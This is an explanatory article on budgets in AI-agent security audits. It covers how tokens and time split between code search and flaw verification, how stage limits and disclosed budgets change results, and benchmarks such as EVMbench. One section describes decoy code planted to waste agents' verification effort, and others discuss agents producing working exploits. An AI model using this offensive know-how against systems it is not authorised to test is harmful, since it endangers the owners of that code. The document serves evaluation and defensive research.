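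An evaluator can check whether a backstop is generous enough by recalculating the scores for lower limits, as with token budgets. *AlphaDiana* (2026) did this for 36 combinations of model, agent system and benchmark, and in 35 of them at least one lower limit would have kept 99% of the accuracy. The check is only valid for the hardware and server speeds of the original runs, because on slower machines the same limit could stop runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

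## Where a code audit spends its budget

When a limit covers a whole audit, the agent decides how to divide the budget among reading code, thinking about possible flaws and proving them. Two studies from September and October 2026 measured this division. One found that locating and understanding code used the most tokens, while the other found that verification took almost three quarters of the time. These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies used different boundaries between searching and verifying.

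### The stages and what passes between them

Many audit systems divide the work into stages and give each stage to a separate agent or program.

| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | The repository | A summary of how the program works and where an attacker could get in |
| Finding candidates | The summary and part of the code | Suspected flaws, each with a location and a reason |
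| Verifying | A candidate and the code around it | A verdict, often with an input that triggers the flaw |
| Removing duplicates | The findings so far | One finding per underlying flaw |
| Reporting | The remaining findings | A report, sometimes with a proposed repair |

The map saves later stages from exploring the project from scratch. In *Mjolnir* (2026), a system that audits the firmware and hardware designs of security chips, one agent surveys the project and every later agent receives its summary. In *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare describes a pipeline it runs on its own code. Three agents map each repository, and this stage can also generate attack types suited to the project, beyond about ten standard ones.

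Mjolnir then searches file by file, while Cloudflare assigns one agent to each kind of attack. A candidate needs to come with enough information for the next stage to work on it. *AgenticVulHunter* (2026), which checks only the latest changes to a program, passes on the suspicious line, the reason for choosing it, the model's confidence and the 15 lines on either side. This is little context, so the verifier may still have to read a lot of code.

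Verification often starts with checks that use little of the budget. Cloudflare first uses ordinary code to confirm that the files named in a finding exist, which takes no tokens, and then has a separate agent try to disprove the finding. The scanner in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) looks for code that matches rules drawn from past security fixes. It checks candidates against the source code in small groups, then gives each remaining candidate to an agent that tries to trigger the flaw in a running program. As the number of candidates falls, the scanner spends more of the budget on each one and requires stronger proof.

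Systems remove duplicate findings at different points. Mjolnir does it before the first review to avoid verifying the same flaw twice. Cloudflare does it during the search and again in a second system that collects findings from several sources. That system held 13,841 findings in June 2026, or nearly 96 million possible pairs, so ordinary code makes a short list of possible matches for each finding and an agent compares only those.

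Reporting can use very little of the budget. Cloudflare does it with a script that uses no model. But *Chai* (2026), a system that looks for misuse of cryptographic libraries, has a person check every report before filing it, and a token budget doesn't include that person's time.

The stages don't always run in a fixed order. Cloudflare's later stages, for example, keep creating new search tasks. Other systems, such as the one in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), run the stages in sequence and give each a fixed number of iterations.

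Most candidates never become findings that someone acts on. Cloudflare's search produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Another tool's findings brought the total to 13,841. Of these, 5,442 were duplicates and 1,154 were low-risk or belonged to a different repository, which left 7,245 for the engineering teams. The budget for each useful finding therefore has to cover a lot of work on candidates that were later discarded.

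### What 200 runs spent their tokens on

In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave four agents the same ten tasks from CyberGym, the benchmark of known memory flaws. Codex used GPT-5.5, and OpenCode, Cybench and EnIGMA used DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent attempted every task once on its own and once with each of four add-ons meant to reduce costs. Only 40 of the 200 runs were without an add-on.

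The agents received the source code, the point where test inputs enter the program and some guidance on the input format, but no description of the flaw. Each run had a limit of 7,200 seconds. A run succeeded if any submitted file crashed the vulnerable version, even if the crash came from a flaw other than the one in the benchmark.

The researchers then labelled all 32,924 turns by purpose. A text search counted as understanding code if the agent was looking for a file, and as vulnerability reasoning if it was checking a suspected vulnerability. They also recorded what blocked each of the 67 failed runs and expressed this as a failure weight.

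| Activity | Share of tokens | Share of failure weight |
|---|---|---|
| Locating and understanding code | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| Reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it | 17.3% | 40.3% |
| Everything else | 39.6% | 31.3% |

The last row includes setting up the environment, building and running test inputs, and the add-ons' own use of models.

The token shares for understanding code and vulnerability reasoning depend heavily on where the line between the two is drawn. A script produced the first set of labels, which put understanding code at 55.8% and vulnerability reasoning at 4.8%. GPT-6 Astra checked these labels and found that the script had often mislabelled the testing of a suspicion as general reading. The correction moved 3,065 turns from understanding code to vulnerability reasoning. Two of the researchers then labelled 200 random turns without seeing the script's labels, and their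 agreed labels matched the corrected ones 94% of the time. The final shares are probably reasonable, but a slightly different rule for separating the two activities could easily produce quite different ones.

The tokens also include resent conversation history, so much of the 43.1% may be text the agents had already read.

The shares also differ between agents. EnIGMA used 60.3% of its tokens on understanding code, while OpenCode used 39.7%. Cybench used its largest share, 29.5%, on vulnerability reasoning.

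### What failure weight measures

Each failed run contributes one unit of failure weight, divided equally among the obstacles that Lu and Chen identified in it. If an agent never understood the relevant code and couldn't get the program to build, code understanding and the environment each receive half a unit. Vulnerability reasoning received 27.0 of the 67 units, and code understanding received 19.0.

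The equal split is a convention, and one obstacle may have mattered far more than the other. The researchers describe the weights as observed obstacles and do not claim that removing one would have made the run succeed. One person assigned all the obstacles, and nobody checked them independently.

The table's two columns are also not closely comparable, because the token shares cover all 200 runs and the failure weights cover only the 67 that failed. Of those 67, 60 came from Cybench and EnIGMA, and OpenCode had none. The 40.3% therefore mostly reflects the failures of one model in two scaffolds.

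Still, it makes sense that reasoning about the trigger would be a common obstacle. In the researchers' example, a program copies part of its input into an eight-byte buffer. The second byte of the input sets how many bytes to copy, but the copy happens only if the first byte is 1 and the input is long enough to supply that many bytes. An input of 1, then 9, then at least nine more bytes would overflow the buffer. An agent that reads only the copying function would miss the conditions on the first byte and the input length.

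Many of the failed runs never tested an idea. In 38 of the 67, the logs contain no result from running a test input. The time limit probably ended many of the failed runs, which would make them capped failures. For example, EnIGMA with one of the add-ons failed on eight of its ten tasks and used 64,951 of the 72,000 seconds available.

### Ten successes for $8.58, five for $49.34

Three of the agents used the same model, so comparing their results shows how much the scaffold can matter. The table covers the runs without add-ons, and the totals include failed runs.

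| Scaffold | Tasks solved, of 10 | Total time | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | 1.9 hours | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | 10.8 hours | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | 5 | 13.5 hours | $49.34 | $9.87 |

Lu and Chen suspect the difference has to do with how the scaffolds handle long conversations. Cybench and EnIGMA cut off old history, so the agent may lose something it has worked out and have to reread the code. Cutting the history can also make caching less effective, because providers generally recognise repeated text only if it is unchanged from the beginning of the conversation. The scaffolds also differ in other ways, including their tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause.

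Some of the extra spending probably results from failure. An agent that finds a crash can stop, while one that doesn't can keep going for two hours. OpenCode took about 12 minutes per task on average, and the other two took more than an hour. Longer runs would make weaker agents look expensive even if every scaffold used tokens at the same rate.

Spending more with the add-ons didn't reliably improve results either. CodeGraph, which lets the agent look up which functions call each other, raised EnIGMA's cost from $21.06 to $58.22, while EnIGMA's successes fell from five to two. PAgent, which reports how much of the program a test input reached, cut Cybench's cost from $49.34 to $15.25, while Cybench's successes rose from five to six. Only 39 of the 160 runs with an add-on succeeded at a lower cost than a successful run without it.

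An add-on can cost more than it saves. Revelio analyses a file in advance and gives the agent a ranked list of suspicions. The list cut the main model's cost in Codex to 0.61 times its previous level, but preparing it brought the total to 1.15 times that level. The information an add-on provides may also not help with the agent's current problem. For example, knowing which code a test input reached is of little use if the agent has the wrong idea about the flaw.

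Each combination of agent, add-on and task had only one run. This matters little for OpenCode's lead on these ten tasks, since it succeeded in all 50 of its runs, compared with 21 for Cybench and 19 for EnIGMA, but it is a serious problem for the smaller effects. On the first ten tasks, three of the add-ons lowered Codex's total cost by 21% to 27%, while on 20 other tasks the same add-ons raised it by 26% to 41%. It's unclear from single runs whether the difference comes from the tasks or from chance.

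On those 20 tasks, the researchers also tested their own tool, which saves what the agent has learned about how the input reaches a dangerous operation. It cut costs by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without reducing the number of successes. This fits the idea that agents waste tokens working out the same things again, though these results also rest on one run per task.

### How much time verification takes

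*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured wall time instead of tokens across 300 runs in which Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for flaws. A second agent with the same model classified every step as forming a hypothesis, verifying one, or other work. Verification took 73.8% of the time and forming hypotheses took 7.3%.

The study defines verification broadly, to include following data through the program and checking whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, as well as building and running a test input. The researchers also counted steps as verification when they could belong to either category. If the second agent sorted the other steps correctly, the 73.8% for verification is therefore an upper bound and the 7.3% for the other category is a lower bound.

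On average, verifying one hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming one. Dividing the overall time shares by the overall counts gives a ratio of about 13 instead.

The agents formed 9,551 hypotheses, or about 32 per run, and began to verify 7,301 of them. They abandoned 4,576 of those verifications, or 63%. Some of these may reflect the ordinary work of ruling out flaws rather than wasted effort, because the paper describes verification as ending when the agent either confirms the flaw or abandons the hypothesis. An agent that finds good evidence against a hypothesis and moves on has therefore abandoned it too.

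### How both results can be true

The two sets of labels overlap. Suppose an agent suspects that a length in the input is unsafe and reads three more functions to see whether anything checks it. Zhang and colleagues would count this as verification, while Lu and Chen would count it as vulnerability reasoning. Lu and Chen would count building and running a test input separately, and neither of their two largest categories corresponds to verification as a whole.

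The invented audit of the unpacking tool shows how much this matters. The table gives the labels that seem closest in each study.

| Turns | Lu and Chen | Zhang and colleagues | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: searches the code, opens files | Understanding code | Forming a hypothesis | 8% | 8% |
| 3: suspects the length, checks another file | Vulnerability reasoning | Verification | 19% | 13% |
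| 4–5: builds the tool, tests two archives | Building and running tests | Verification | 47% | 71% |
| 6: writes the report | Other | Other | 26% | 8% |

Vulnerability reasoning takes 19% of this run's tokens under the first set of labels, and verification takes 84% of its time under the second, though both figures describe the same six turns.

In this run, testing takes a larger share of the time than of the tokens because the agent has to wait for a build and for the provider, but this isn't always so. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (2026) reports both time and tokens for iFinder, a system that audits the software behind mobile phone networks. iFinder's discovery agent looks for missing checks, its vetting agent compares each candidate with the official protocol, and its exploitation agent tries to trigger the flaw, with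 up to five rounds of refinement.

| Stage | Average time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 280 seconds | 2.1 million |
| Vetting | 230 seconds | 3.3 million |
| Exploitation | 200 seconds | 4.4 million |

Discovery took the most time and the fewest tokens, while exploitation took the least time and the most tokens. In the system's tests, discovery produced 98 candidates, of which 62 were false. Vetting reduced the false ones to 19, so 55 candidates went on to exploitation, which removed another 7. If the token and time figures come from the same tests, exploitation used about 3.7 times as many tokens per candidate as discovery and 1.3 times as much time. Checking a candidate through both vetting and exploitation took 5.3 times as many tokens and 2.1 times as much time as finding it.

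The ratio of 2.1 is well below the 11.1 for Qwen3.8-Flash, perhaps partly because iFinder's discovery agent already traces each suspicious operation back to the incoming message. Under the broader definition, that tracing would count as verification.

The two studies' figures could differ even with identical labels, because their agents had different tasks and the studies combined the results differently. Lu and Chen's agents needed only one crash from a known entry point, while Qwen3.8-Flash could keep forming new hypotheses. Lu and Chen added up the tokens from all runs, so longer runs count more, while Zhang and colleagues calculated the shares for each run and then averaged them.

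Figures from working systems need similar care. Cloudflare reports that almost all its computing budget goes to searching for candidates, but that search stage includes much of what Zhang and colleagues would call verification. The search agents also compile pieces of code and try to crash them, and each confirmed finding needs a working test. The figure therefore doesn't show that verification takes little compute, and a tighter limit on the search stage would leave less room for testing as well as for searching.

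## What a separate limit on each audit stage does to the findings

An evaluator can give a staged audit one budget for all its stages or a separate limit for each. With one shared budget, a long search can leave nothing for verification. Separate limits prevent that, but they also set in advance how the audit divides its effort, and a division that suits one model can hold back another.

### How a stage limit acts

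Take an audit with two stages. The agent searches for *S* minutes and needs *h* minutes to form each candidate. It then verifies for *V* minutes and needs *v* minutes per candidate. If a share *p* of the candidates is real and verification is always right, the average number of confirmed flaws is about

*C* = *p* × min(*S*/*h*, *V*/*v*).

Here *S*/*h* is the number of candidates the agent can form and *V*/*v* is the number it can verify. If the search stage is too short, the agent runs out of candidates and misses the flaws in code it never reached. If the verification stage is too short, the agent leaves some real flaws unconfirmed. Extra time for the other stage doesn't help in either case.

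With a shared budget of *B* minutes, an agent that verifies each candidate as soon as it forms it confirms about *pB*/(*h* + *v*) flaws. Separate limits can match this only if they divide the time in the ratio of *h* to *v*, which differs between models. Qwen3.8-Flash took about 11 times as long to verify a candidate as to form one, so it would need about a twelfth of the time for searching. A model that takes equally long for both would need half.

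Unused time in one stage is lost unless the system carries it over to another. Carrying time from search to verification helps only if the search ends early. Carrying it from verification back to search requires a system that can resume searching after it has started to verify.

A verifier that runs out of time can make an audit miss real flaws or report false ones, depending on whether it has to prove findings or disprove them. Suppose 10 of 40 candidate flaws are real, and the verifier has time to settle half of the real ones and half of the false ones. An audit that reports only what the verifier has proved will list 5 real flaws and no false ones, while an audit that reports everything the verifier hasn't disproved will list all 10 real flaws and 15 false ones.

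### Two models that swap places

Suppose two hypothetical models each have 120 minutes for an audit. A quarter of each model's candidate findings are real, and verification is always right. Model A takes 0.5 minutes to form a candidate and 5.5 minutes to verify it. Model B takes 2 minutes to form a candidate and 4 minutes to verify it. The table counts only completed verifications.

| Minutes for search / verification | A: formed | A: verified | A: flaws confirmed | B: formed | B: verified | B: flaws confirmed |
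|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 60 | 120 | 10 | 2.5 | 30 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 20 / 100 | 40 | 18 | 4.5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Shared budget | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Both models need six minutes per candidate in total, so they tie under a shared budget. With a 60/60 split, B confirms 50% more flaws than A, but with a 20/100 split, A confirms 80% more than B. The ranking reverses even though the models, the code and the total time are the same.

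With the 60/60 split, A ends with 110 candidates it had no time to verify. With the 20/100 split, B verifies all ten of its candidates in 40 minutes and cannot use the remaining hour. If it could return to searching, it would find and verify ten more candidates in that hour and reach 5 confirmed flaws.

A would do best with 10 minutes for searching and 110 for verifying, and B with 40 and 80. Each would then confirm 5 flaws. But if an evaluator used A's best split for both models, B would confirm only 1.25. This could easily happen by accident if a team develops its audit system with one model and later uses the same settings to compare several.

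The example assumes that the agent verifies candidates in no particular order, but good ranking can make up for a short verification stage. If A ranked its 120 candidates so well that half of the top ten were real, it would confirm 5 flaws even with the 60/60 split.

A budget shared across stages avoids a fixed split, but the agent has to decide when to stop searching. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as part of a "playbook", a set of written instructions that the system revises after each round of practice audits. With an empty playbook, an agent using GPT-5.4 produced working exploits for 4 of 371 known flaws. With the revised playbook, the same model in the same scaffold produced 23. The playbook also covers what to look for and what counts as evidence, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from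 better decisions about when to stop.

### Drop, report or mark as undecided

When verification ends before the agent has checked every candidate, the evaluator needs a rule for handling the unchecked ones. That rule affects both precision (the share of reported findings that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the audit reports).

Suppose the code in the 60/60 example contains 40 flaws and each real candidate identifies a different flaw. A's 120 candidates then include 30 real flaws, and B's 30 candidates include 7.5 on average.

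| Rule for unverified candidates | A: findings reported | A: precision | A: recall | B: findings reported | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.5 | 100% | 6% | 3.75 | 100% | 9% |
| Report them | 112.5 | 27% | 75% | 18.75 | 40% | 19% |

B has higher recall if the evaluator drops unverified candidates, but A has far higher recall if the evaluator reports them. A benchmark that measures only recall would therefore favor A in the second case, even though someone would have to sort through more than 80 false findings.

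The third option is to mark unverified candidates as undecided. A's report would then list 2.5 confirmed flaws and 110 undecided candidates, which shows that verification was the bottleneck, but a person or another run would still have to check those 110.

Without such a label, readers can mistake the effect of a limit for a result of verification. AgentField's *SEC-AF*, an open-source audit tool, verifies only the top 30 findings at its standard depth. On a deliberately vulnerable web application, it produced 106 raw findings, which it reduced to 61 by merging duplicates. It then confirmed 28, rejected one and left one inconclusive. These add up to 30, so the tool apparently never verified the other 31.

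AgentField credits verification with the drop from 61 findings to 30 and claims a 94% reduction in noise. But the verifier rejected only one finding, and most of the drop seems to come from the limit. The 94% also doesn't match the published counts, which fall from 106 findings to 28, a reduction of 74%, much of it from merging duplicates. If half of the 31 unverified findings were real, the tool left out about 15 real flaws.

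Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof as fake, which protects its engineers from false reports but can also discard real flaws that are hard to trigger. To soften this rule, it puts plausible candidates that need manual reproduction in a separate category. It also lets agents request something they lack, such as a particular operating system, and repeats the task once a person has supplied it. Agents had made 25,472 such requests across 128 repositories by June 2026.

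A candidate that drops out of Cloudflare's pipeline may therefore still be real. The company says its initial rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, while the share of findings it considers reliable rose from 35% to 58%. If the 11% and 58% figures describe the same candidates, nearly a third were neither initially rejected nor considered reliable. These would include duplicates and candidates awaiting reproduction.

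### Limits in working audit tools

The open-source tool *audit* (evilsocket, 2026) has eight stages and is based on an earlier description of Cloudflare's pipeline. The example command in its documentation allows 15 initial search tasks, one running agent at a time and a total cost of $30. The documentation warns that a real codebase can produce 15 to 50 search tasks and more than 25 findings to verify.

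The limit of 15 applies only to the first round of searching. Later stages can add tasks for neglected parts of the code or for places that resemble a confirmed flaw. Running one agent at a time makes the audit slower but doesn't reduce the total work. It probably reduces overspending, because the tool checks the cost between search tasks and fewer tasks are in progress when the money runs out.

All eight stages share the $30, and the example reserves none of it for verification, so an expensive search could leave many candidates unverified. By default, evilsocket also uses Claude Opus 4.7 for verification and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 for search, so a dollar buys fewer tokens in verification. If the user provides a running copy of the target program, the tool discards any finding that the agents can't reproduce there.

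Cloudflare sets a maximum number of tasks for each repository and runs 50 to 200 workers in parallel. It budgets by repository because costs vary widely, and it wants to spend more where the agents are finding flaws. This makes sense for a company fixing its own code, but in a benchmark the same policy would give more budget to models that find something early, which would make scores harder to compare.

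Cloudflare's search stage also runs more than one pass. The system divides each repository into combinations of code area and attack type, then creates new tasks for those the agents have barely covered. Each additional pass costs about half as much as the first, so two additional passes double the cost of searching. If a search agent finds nothing, the system runs the task again. This seems worthwhile because a single run of Cloudflare's first, simpler version found only about half of the flaws that several runs found together.

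SEC-AF comes closest to the fixed splits in the example. *How we ran a 250-agent security audit for 90 cents* (Radha, 2026) gives SEC-AF's default split of the cost budget as 10% for mapping the code, 45% for searching and 45% for verifying. At most four search agents and three verification agents run at once. An equal split between searching and verifying suits a model that spends about the same on both, but with a model like A it would leave many candidates unverified.

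A SEC-AF search agent also stops if it has inspected 30 files without finding a credible lead. This saves money when the code has no flaws of the kind the agent is looking for. But in a large project, the agent may need to inspect far more than 30 files, and stopping early then lowers recall even if most of the search budget is unused.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS (2026), instead lets customers of its automated penetration-testing service set one limit on total task-hours, such as 20 or 30, shared by all parallel tasks. Ten tasks running at once would use up 20 task-hours in two hours.

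### What happens when verification is missing

No published experiment seems to keep the total budget fixed and change only how an audit divides it between stages. The closest studies remove verification or divert effort away from it. They give good reason to believe that stage limits matter, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* and two other papers from 2026 compared systems with and without a stage that filters findings.

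| System | Measure | With the stage | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-contract auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Detection rate | 78.9% | 92.5% |
| Smart-contract auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5 | False-positive rate | 49.1% | 86.2% |
| Offensive-security agent | Median precision | 47.1% | 35.3% |
| Offensive-security agent | Recall | 25% | 20% |
| Access-control auditor | Precision | 50.8% | 40.5% |

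The first system, described in *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), audits programs that run on a blockchain. Its verifier removed many false findings but also some real ones, which were probably mostly of low severity, according to the paper. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the verifier still raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.37 to 0.63.

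*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) found that removing a filtering stage made no statistically significant difference to recall. The researchers had preregistered the experiment, committing to their analysis in advance. The stage also corrected severity ratings, so removing it changed more than the filtering. A model judged the precision of the findings, and the planned human check was still pending.

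In *ABSENTIA* (2026), an audit system for web applications, the extra stage tries to disprove findings about missing access checks. It cut the number of reports by about a third and changed recall by one flaw out of 30. The precision gain is less certain than it looks, since a model also measured it. In a sample of 73 findings, the shares confirmed with and without the stage differed by 7 percentage points when the model judged them, but by only 1 point when a human reviewer did.

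The larger effect in *ABSENTIA* came from the search stage. When the system searched the application separately for each route (an address to which a user can send requests), it found 18 of the 30 flaws instead of 3. A longer search stage might therefore help little if the agent keeps looking in the same places, and a well-organised search could find more flaws within the same limit.

All three comparisons show the extreme case in which verification has no budget. Half the usual budget would probably produce results somewhere in between, but not necessarily halfway. If the verifier checks the most doubtful candidates first, the first half of its budget could remove most of the false findings.

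### Decoys that use up verification effort

Zhang and colleagues, whose study of Qwen3.8-Flash measured how long verification takes, also reduced the effort available for real flaws by inserting five decoys into each test codebase. Each decoy looks like a flaw, but its dangerous operation can never run because it depends on a mathematical condition that no input can satisfy. The defender knows this from how the condition was built, but an agent would have to solve a very hard problem to establish it.

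Five models searched 70 codebases with and without decoys. Every run had the same limit of three hours and 300 rounds, and the researchers counted distinct crashes caused by real flaws.

| Model | Share of output tokens spent on decoys | Reduction in real flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (smallest effect) | 30.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (largest effect) | 51.5% | 60.4% |

The other three models fell in between, in the same order on both measures. Under the simple formula, if verification is the bottleneck, an agent that loses a third of its effort should confirm about a third fewer flaws. The actual losses were 8 or 9 points larger than the share of tokens spent on decoys. The labels may have missed some of the effort spent on decoys, or the decoys may have made the agents less effective in other ways.

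The researchers tried one, three and five decoys per codebase with Qwen3.8-Flash, and the model found fewer real flaws with each increase. When they warned it that decoys might be present, it spent less effort on them, but still found 37.2% fewer real flaws than a warned model did in code without decoys. The warning also lowered the number of flaws the model found in that decoy-free code, presumably because it made the model doubt real flaws.

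One control, inserted code that didn't look vulnerable, used more tokens than two weaker kinds of decoy but reduced the number of real flaws found the least. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reading harmless code hardly competes with verification. But both take time from the same three hours, so it isn't obvious why reading should reduce the findings less. The agent may have read the harmless code instead of other code it would otherwise have read.

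The experiment supports the idea that agents confirm fewer flaws when some of their verification effort is wasted. It doesn't show what a shorter verification stage would do, because an agent that knows the stage's limit might choose its candidates more carefully, whereas these agents didn't know which candidates would waste their time.

### One agent or several, with the same verifier

In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) compared five ways of organising a security audit. They used 20 small targets (ten web services and ten compiled programs), each with one known flaw. They tested every arrangement with three models, with and without access to the source code, for 600 runs in total.

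Every arrangement used the same prompts, tools, report format, verifier and limits. Each run could take up to 1,800 seconds and each command up to 300. The arrangements differed in how many suspected flaws, or claims, they would test. The cost per run in the table is calculated from the other published figures.

| Arrangement | Claims tested | Runs with a validated flaw | Cost per run | Cost per validated finding |
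|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Its list, until one succeeds | 50.8% | $0.03 | $0.058 |
| Three independent agents, best result kept | Each agent's own list | 64.2% | $0.09 | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote | Up to two | 45.8% | $0.10 | $0.212 |
| Central planner | One | 36.7% | $0.04 | $0.115 |
| Two branches under a coordinator | Up to two | 51.7% | $0.08 | $0.155 |

Of the designs here, the central planner comes closest to a strict limit on verification. It lists several claims but tests only the first, so it fails unless the real flaw is listed first. It had the lowest success rate and cost more per run than the single agent, which can work through its whole list. But the planner also divides the work differently, so the one-claim limit may explain only part of the difference in results.

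The three independent agents found the most flaws but spent about three times as much as the single agent. The equal limits capped time per run, not spending. Over 120 runs, they validated 16 more flaws than the single agent and cost about $7.50 more, or 47 cents for each additional flaw. That is about eight times the single agent's average cost per finding.

The time limit probably had little effect on these results, since the median run lasted 85 seconds and the average was 152. The targets had only 15 to 44 lines of code each, so searching them took almost no effort. The balance between searching and verifying could be very different in a real repository.

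The detection rate also depends on how unverified findings are counted. In 49 runs, the system named the right type of flaw but couldn't prove it. Counting those runs as successes raises the overall detection rate from 49.8% to 58.0%. The rate for compiled programs rises from 25.3% to 41.7%, while the rate for web services doesn't change.

All 49 of these runs were on four targets whose flaws no model or arrangement ever validated. The flaws include a race condition, which depends on exact timing, and a use of memory that the program has already released. A longer verification stage probably wouldn't have helped, since even the three independent agents never succeeded and most runs ended long before the time limit. The validation method may have been unsuitable for these flaws.

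### EVMbench and its re-evaluation

EVMbench tests searching for vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate tasks. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released it in February 2026. It contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often control money. The agent writes an audit report in one type of task, attacks a running copy of the contracts in another, and repairs the code in a third.

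*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, March 2026) repeated the detection and exploitation tests with more combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, keeping the tasks, isolated containers and graders the same. It tested 26 combinations on detection and 15 on exploitation, mostly with one attempt per task, so small differences between combinations mean little.

| Model | Detection score | Exploitation score |
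|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 45.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro was last of the 26 combinations at detection but tied for fourth at exploitation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was fourth at detection and tenth at exploitation. These scores suggest that some models are stronger at detection and others at exploitation, so an audit that gives one stage more budget could favor some of them. The scores don't directly test the example with models A and B, because they don't measure how long each stage takes.

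EVMbench concluded that the main difficulty was finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Part of the evidence is that GPT-5.2's exploitation score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% with a hint about how the flaw worked, and to 95.8% with further information about the grading. The first kind of hint gives the agent much of what a search stage would produce, without using any of its budget.

Peng and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They tested models on 22 attacks on real contracts that happened after mid-February 2026, by which time all the models had been released. The best model detected the flaw in 65% of the incidents the researchers could grade. But none of five agents carried out a profitable attack in any of the 22 incidents, even with six hours for each.

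The agents spent most of that time reading code and checking the state of the blockchain without settling on an attack. Some gave up after repeated failures. The paper doesn't report how many were still working when the six hours ended, so some of the 110 failures may be runs that the time limit cut off. The tasks were also stricter than EVMbench's, because the agents received no hints and had to make a profit. The result shows that exploitation can be the harder stage, but it doesn't show that this would still be true with a longer limit.

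Unfinished runs also affect the detection scores. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenCode scaffold submitted reports for only 35 of 40 audits because some runs timed out. Its score of 35.8% is still out of all 120 flaws, so any flaw in the five missing audits counts as a miss. Even so, it scored higher than the same model in Claude Code, which submitted 38 reports and scored 30.8%.

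For the real incidents, the researchers left out runs they couldn't grade because of timeouts or grading failures. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 of 20 flaws (65.0%) and GPT-5.3-Codex detected 13 of 22 (59.1%). If Opus's two missing runs had counted as failures, as such runs did in the original tasks, the models would have tied.

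## Whether agents adapt to a budget they are told about

An agent can ration its effort only if it knows there is a limit. Two evaluators can enforce the same 40-turn limit on the same audit and still run different tests if only one tells the agent about the limit.

### Hidden limits, stated limits and countdowns

An evaluator can hide the limit, state it once in the instructions, or have the scaffold show a countdown after every step. If the limit is hidden, the scaffold stops the run without warning. In an audit with a limit of 40 turns, these three approaches would probably affect the agent as follows.

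| What the agent knows | Planning | Stopping | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plans as if it could continue indefinitely | The run may end in the middle of a test | Missing, if the agent leaves its report until last |
| The total, stated once | Can decide how many files to read before testing | Has to keep count to know when to stop | Depends on whether it remembers the limit |
| The remaining turns, at every step | Can change the plan as turns run out | Can keep the last turns for the report | More likely to be complete, but possibly rushed |

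An agent can count its turns from the conversation, but it can't tell how much time has passed. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that elapsed time is no longer proportional to the number of tokens a model generates when the model also waits for tools. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives agents one command for checking their time budget and another for their token budget, so an agent has to run them to see how much it has left.

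Whether an agent is told its budget is therefore a test condition, and two scores under the same limit may not be comparable if only one of the agents knew the limit. Disclosure also adds to the doubt about scores that evaluators calculate by cutting longer runs short.

The cleanest test keeps the limit fixed and changes only what the agent is told. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes such an experiment for coding agents. One group is told its token budget, a second has the same budget but isn't told, and a third gets a placebo, a neutral sentence as long as the budget statement. The placebo is included because any added instruction might change an agent's behavior.

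### What a countdown of tool calls added

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited how many web searches and page visits an agent could make. They compared an agent that had no budget signal with one that had a "Budget Tracker", which showed the used and remaining calls after every tool result. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer.

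| Limit per tool | Budget signal | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | None | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | None | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Tracker | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Without the tracker, raising the budget tenfold added only 2.3 points, because the agent hardly used the extra budget. Fewer than 1% of runs reached even a limit of 50 searches. With the tracker and 10 calls per tool, the agent did as well as it had with 100 calls per tool and no tracker, at about two thirds of the cost.

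Liu and colleagues argue that the tracker also helps agents use larger budgets. These figures support that only weakly, since accuracy with the tracker rose by just 1.8 points, to 14.6%, when the limit went from 10 to 100. A more elaborate system checked each proposed answer, then used any remaining budget to continue or start again. It reached 24.6% with the same limit of 100, but made 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much as the plain agent.

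The tracker had a much larger effect on coding. On SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% of tasks without the tracker and 55.4% with it. With a limit of 70, it solved 63.0% without the tracker and 70.0% with it. Agents used about 46 calls on average under the limit of 50, so many runs must have come close to it. An agent that doesn't know it is close to the limit can fail to submit a good repair in time. This probably explains much of the gain, and why the gain was smaller at the higher limit.

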